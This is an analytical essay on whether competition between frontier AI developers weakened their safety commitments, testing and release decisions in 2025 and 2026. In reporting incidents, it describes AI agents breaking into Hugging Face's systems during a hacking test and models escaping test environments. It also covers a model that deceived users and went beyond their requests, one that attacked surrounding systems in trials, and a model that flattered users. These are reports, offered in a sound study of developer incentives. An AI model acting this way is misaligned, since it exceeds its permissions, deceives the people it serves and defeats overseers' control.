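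OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary launch decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models that other companies have already released. The framework does not require OpenAI to disclose how much weight it gives this risk. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make a launch look more acceptable without OpenAI invoking the exception.

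The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser clause than OpenAI's. The company writes that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether" other organisations adopt similar ones, because some protections are worth much less to society unless all the relevant developers apply them. The clause does not include a promise like OpenAI's to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

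Anthropic began with the firmest commitment. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

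Even this policy came to include an exception, in a footnote to the October 2024 version. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own addition to the risk would be small. It promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. By the spring of 2025, all three companies had said in writing that they might accept more risk if a rival did.

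### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

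The gap between the two lists is widest for AI that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish risk reports that outside experts review. These measures might provide the same level of safety, but Anthropic does not guarantee that they will.

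An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay. The last row of the table below is the case it leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
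| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close race in which some competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

A close race with a careless rival is also where the joint model predicts the most trouble, because the competitive gain is large and the least cautious developer determines the outcome. The appendix could help in the other cases. In a stag hunt, where each developer would be careful as long as the others were, a conditional promise gives the others the reason they need to expect restraint. But the promise works only if developers can verify each other's safeguards, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information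 to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic publicly gave competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

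The timing suggests that the old rules were becoming more demanding. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said such judgments were more subjective than it would like. A company might want to drop a rule because it is about to become burdensome, or equally because it depends on a threshold nobody can measure. Even a developer without rivals would have had the second reason.

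Anthropic had made a similar, smaller change on May 14, 2025, when it narrowed a security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic's stated reason was that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing a model, not from the few employees able to steal one. That may well be right, but the timing was also convenient, because the narrower standard was easier to meet before the release.

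Honest error about the danger is a poor explanation for the 2026 change. Anthropic did not claim that the risk had fallen, and it published stricter measures that it wanted everyone to take. That fits competitive gain under the common-rule test, but it also fits a sincere belief that pausing alone would do more harm than good. The promise to delay when clearly ahead counts slightly in favour of sincerity, because a company interested only in profit would want to exploit a lead. However, the promise applies only if Anthropic itself judges that there is "clear evidence" of such a lead.

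Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. He considers it oversimplified but not wrong to say that competitive pressure made the company weaken its commitments. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but that freedom reassures rivals much less than a commitment would.

### Less testing in 2025

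In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, after allowing months for GPT-4 two years earlier. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. The newspaper linked the shorter schedule to competition from Meta, Google and xAI, while OpenAI attributed it to more efficient methods, including automated tests.

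The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* discusses these reports alongside OpenAI's framework from the same month, which does rely heavily on automation. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, followed by slower expert investigations if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. Automated tests can replace some human work, but they are less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to test for.

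If pressure from rivals caused the cut in testing time, that points to competitive gain or motivated belief. But the evidence doesn't rule out that the new tests found as much in days as the old ones had in months.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a May 2 review, OpenAI said that automated tests and trials with a small group of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and they chose to launch, which OpenAI admitted was "the wrong call".

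The release looks mostly like an honest error. OpenAI reversed it quickly when outside evidence arrived, and could have made the same mistake without a rival's launch. But the way it weighed the evidence fits motivated belief. Users' approval was reassuring and commercially attractive, while the testers' doubts were inconvenient and hard to quantify. Users may like flattery, so their approval was weak evidence that the model was safe. OpenAI could undo the release within days, which it could not have done if it had published the model's weights.

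xAI's release of Grok 4 that July left outsiders with less to go on. The company launched the model without the safety report that its main competitors usually publish. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it did not publish a report until August.

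The missing report is evidence that xAI disclosed less, not necessarily that it tested less. xAI may have wanted to launch quickly, or it may have thought its model was safe and the report a formality. The critics worked for xAI's rivals, which gave them a reason to object, but anyone could check that the report was missing.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei cited this attack when he called for a slowdown. Soon afterwards OpenAI had another warning, this time about Astra, a more capable model that was not involved in the attack. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of danger in its framework.

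On August 18, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

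The attack itself fits honest error fairly well. OpenAI had misjudged where the danger was, concentrating its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and leaving some other training and testing with tools unmonitored. In April 2025, it had also expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the document when it suspected that Astra had reached that level. But monitoring takes money and time, so the company had an interest in believing that it could safely monitor less. Its account cannot rule out that this interest influenced the decision.

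Other developers had made similar mistakes. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta had also disclosed models escaping their test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Several companies had therefore trusted their test environments too much at about the same time, as we would expect if their errors were correlated.

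The pause also gives a rough idea of how much delay OpenAI would accept. In Gan's model, a racing developer accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3%. By that standard, OpenAI would have accepted a two-week delay only if it expected the delay to cut the chance of a catastrophe by almost 4 percentage points. A developer under a common rule would need a cut of only about 0.1 points. OpenAI may have thought the danger was that large, or it may have been under less pressure than Gan assumes. It may also have feared that another attack would bring lawsuits and drive away customers, or it may have lost less than two weeks because smaller projects continued.

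The delay was short. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical level, and that it had restarted the large training run on August 28. By September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. Only a limited set of organisations had access at first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

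OpenAI had reasons to think the new safeguards worked. It used the Hugging Face attack to build a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do this in 56% of trials when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking work, while the older model refused 59%. Separate systems were meant to catch some of the attempts Astra did not refuse, and OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

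But the company that designed these tests also profited when Astra passed them. It kept warning about racing after the launch, and six days later called the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). OpenAI may still have sincerely thought the model safe enough, but the quick release would also fit motivated belief or a pursuit of competitive gain, and the published evidence does not rule out either.

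### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond users' requests without checking with them. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

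OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so it was still competing.

On September 1, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best behaved as intended. Within four weeks, OpenAI's testing had found that Astra's planned successor failed on deception. A developer that assumed each version would be at least as safe as the last would have been wrong.

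The decision is evidence against the simple claim that competition makes developers release whatever they have. How strongly it counts against weaker forms of the claim depends on the size of the pressure. In the joint model, a developer considering an act with V* = −1 holds back 84% of the time with no shift, 69% with a shift of 0.5 and 16% with a shift of 2. One refusal is therefore about five times as likely with no shift as with a shift of 2, but only 1.2 times as likely as with a shift of 0.5, so it provides almost no evidence about moderate pressure. If the act were plainly disastrous, with V* = −3, even a developer with a shift of 2 would hold back 84% of the time.

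OpenAI may also have had little to gain from this launch. Businesses have reason to avoid an AI agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so competition for customers could have favoured caution in this case. The company already had a strong model on sale. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that it was short of computing power earlier in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A model that customers loved but that endangered people who never used it would be a harder test of a developer's caution.

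Public attention gave OpenAI another reason for caution. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that, two weeks before the decision, Altman said focusing more on safety would have drawbacks but was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies. He also told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). The refusal is consistent with that statement, but also with a calculation that another incident, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, would do OpenAI more harm than a missed launch.

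Most likely, OpenAI's researchers judged the model unsafe and the company thought the harm outweighed whatever it would gain. This could be true even if the company expected some gain or acted partly in its own interest.

### Whether rivals took the place left open

When one developer holds back, others can still take the same step. If one of five developers with a shift of 0.5 drops out, the chance that somebody goes ahead with the V* = −1 act falls only from 84% to 77%. The comparison is inexact because only OpenAI could release GPT-6.1 Astra, while a rival could only release a different model with a similar flaw. OpenAI's refusal therefore removed the danger from that one model but did not stop others from building agents that deceive people.

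Rivals could benefit without hurrying. Other developers continued to release models that autumn, but those models had been in development for months, so the launches show only that the developers did not wait for OpenAI. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. GPT-6 Astra had stayed on sale in the meantime, so customers always had access to one of the company's leading models.

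The August pause left rivals a larger opening because it slowed training as well as a release. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters at the time that it was urgent to prepare for the same kind of development outside the company. At a later staff meeting, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be difficult. In the following weeks, several rival chief executives publicly supported a slowdown, and then came the White House accord, which does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

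OpenAI returned to the problem in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the memo by Altman and Greg Brockman that proposed shared limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the memo, reports that the company said its pause had hurt its competitive position and argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground. Figures on lost customers, lost staff or a smaller research lead would show how much the pause hurt OpenAI. A general statement that restraint hurts a company is weaker evidence, because it also supports OpenAI's case for binding everyone else.

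The pause did produce safety guidance that rivals could use. OpenAI published its new requirements for monitoring and isolating models. On September 28, the day it confirmed the shelving, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for documenting safety before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. If other developers adopt these requirements and guidelines, OpenAI's restraint could reduce errors across the industry even if nobody else slows down, though developers using the same tests would also miss the same problems.

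### Gaps in the record

These decisions are not a fair sample. Most concern OpenAI, partly because it published long accounts of its failures. The Wall Street Journal reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI confirmed it, and other companies may have abandoned models without anyone outside finding out. Missing those cases would make developers look less restrained than they are. Risky releases that happened to cause no harm are just as easy to miss, which would bias the sample the other way.

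The companies also wrote most of the explanations after making their decisions. A better record would contain dated risk estimates from before and after a rival announced a launch. Anthropic's risk reports could eventually provide part of this. The company plans to publish one every three to six months and to have outsiders with no financial stake comment publicly on some of them. But if each report contained one forecast that events could prove right or wrong, it would take 8 to 16 years to collect the 32 needed to detect a bias of 0.5, and forecasts about catastrophes may never be settled.

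Every frontier developer had rivals in 2025 and 2026, so nobody can observe how these companies would have behaved without them. The nearest comparison is between periods when the same company had a larger or smaller lead. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, when it was well ahead. In 2025, with several competitors close behind, some testers reportedly had less than a week to test its o3 model. Competition could explain the difference, but so could the automated tests and two more years of experience with similar models that OpenAI had by then.
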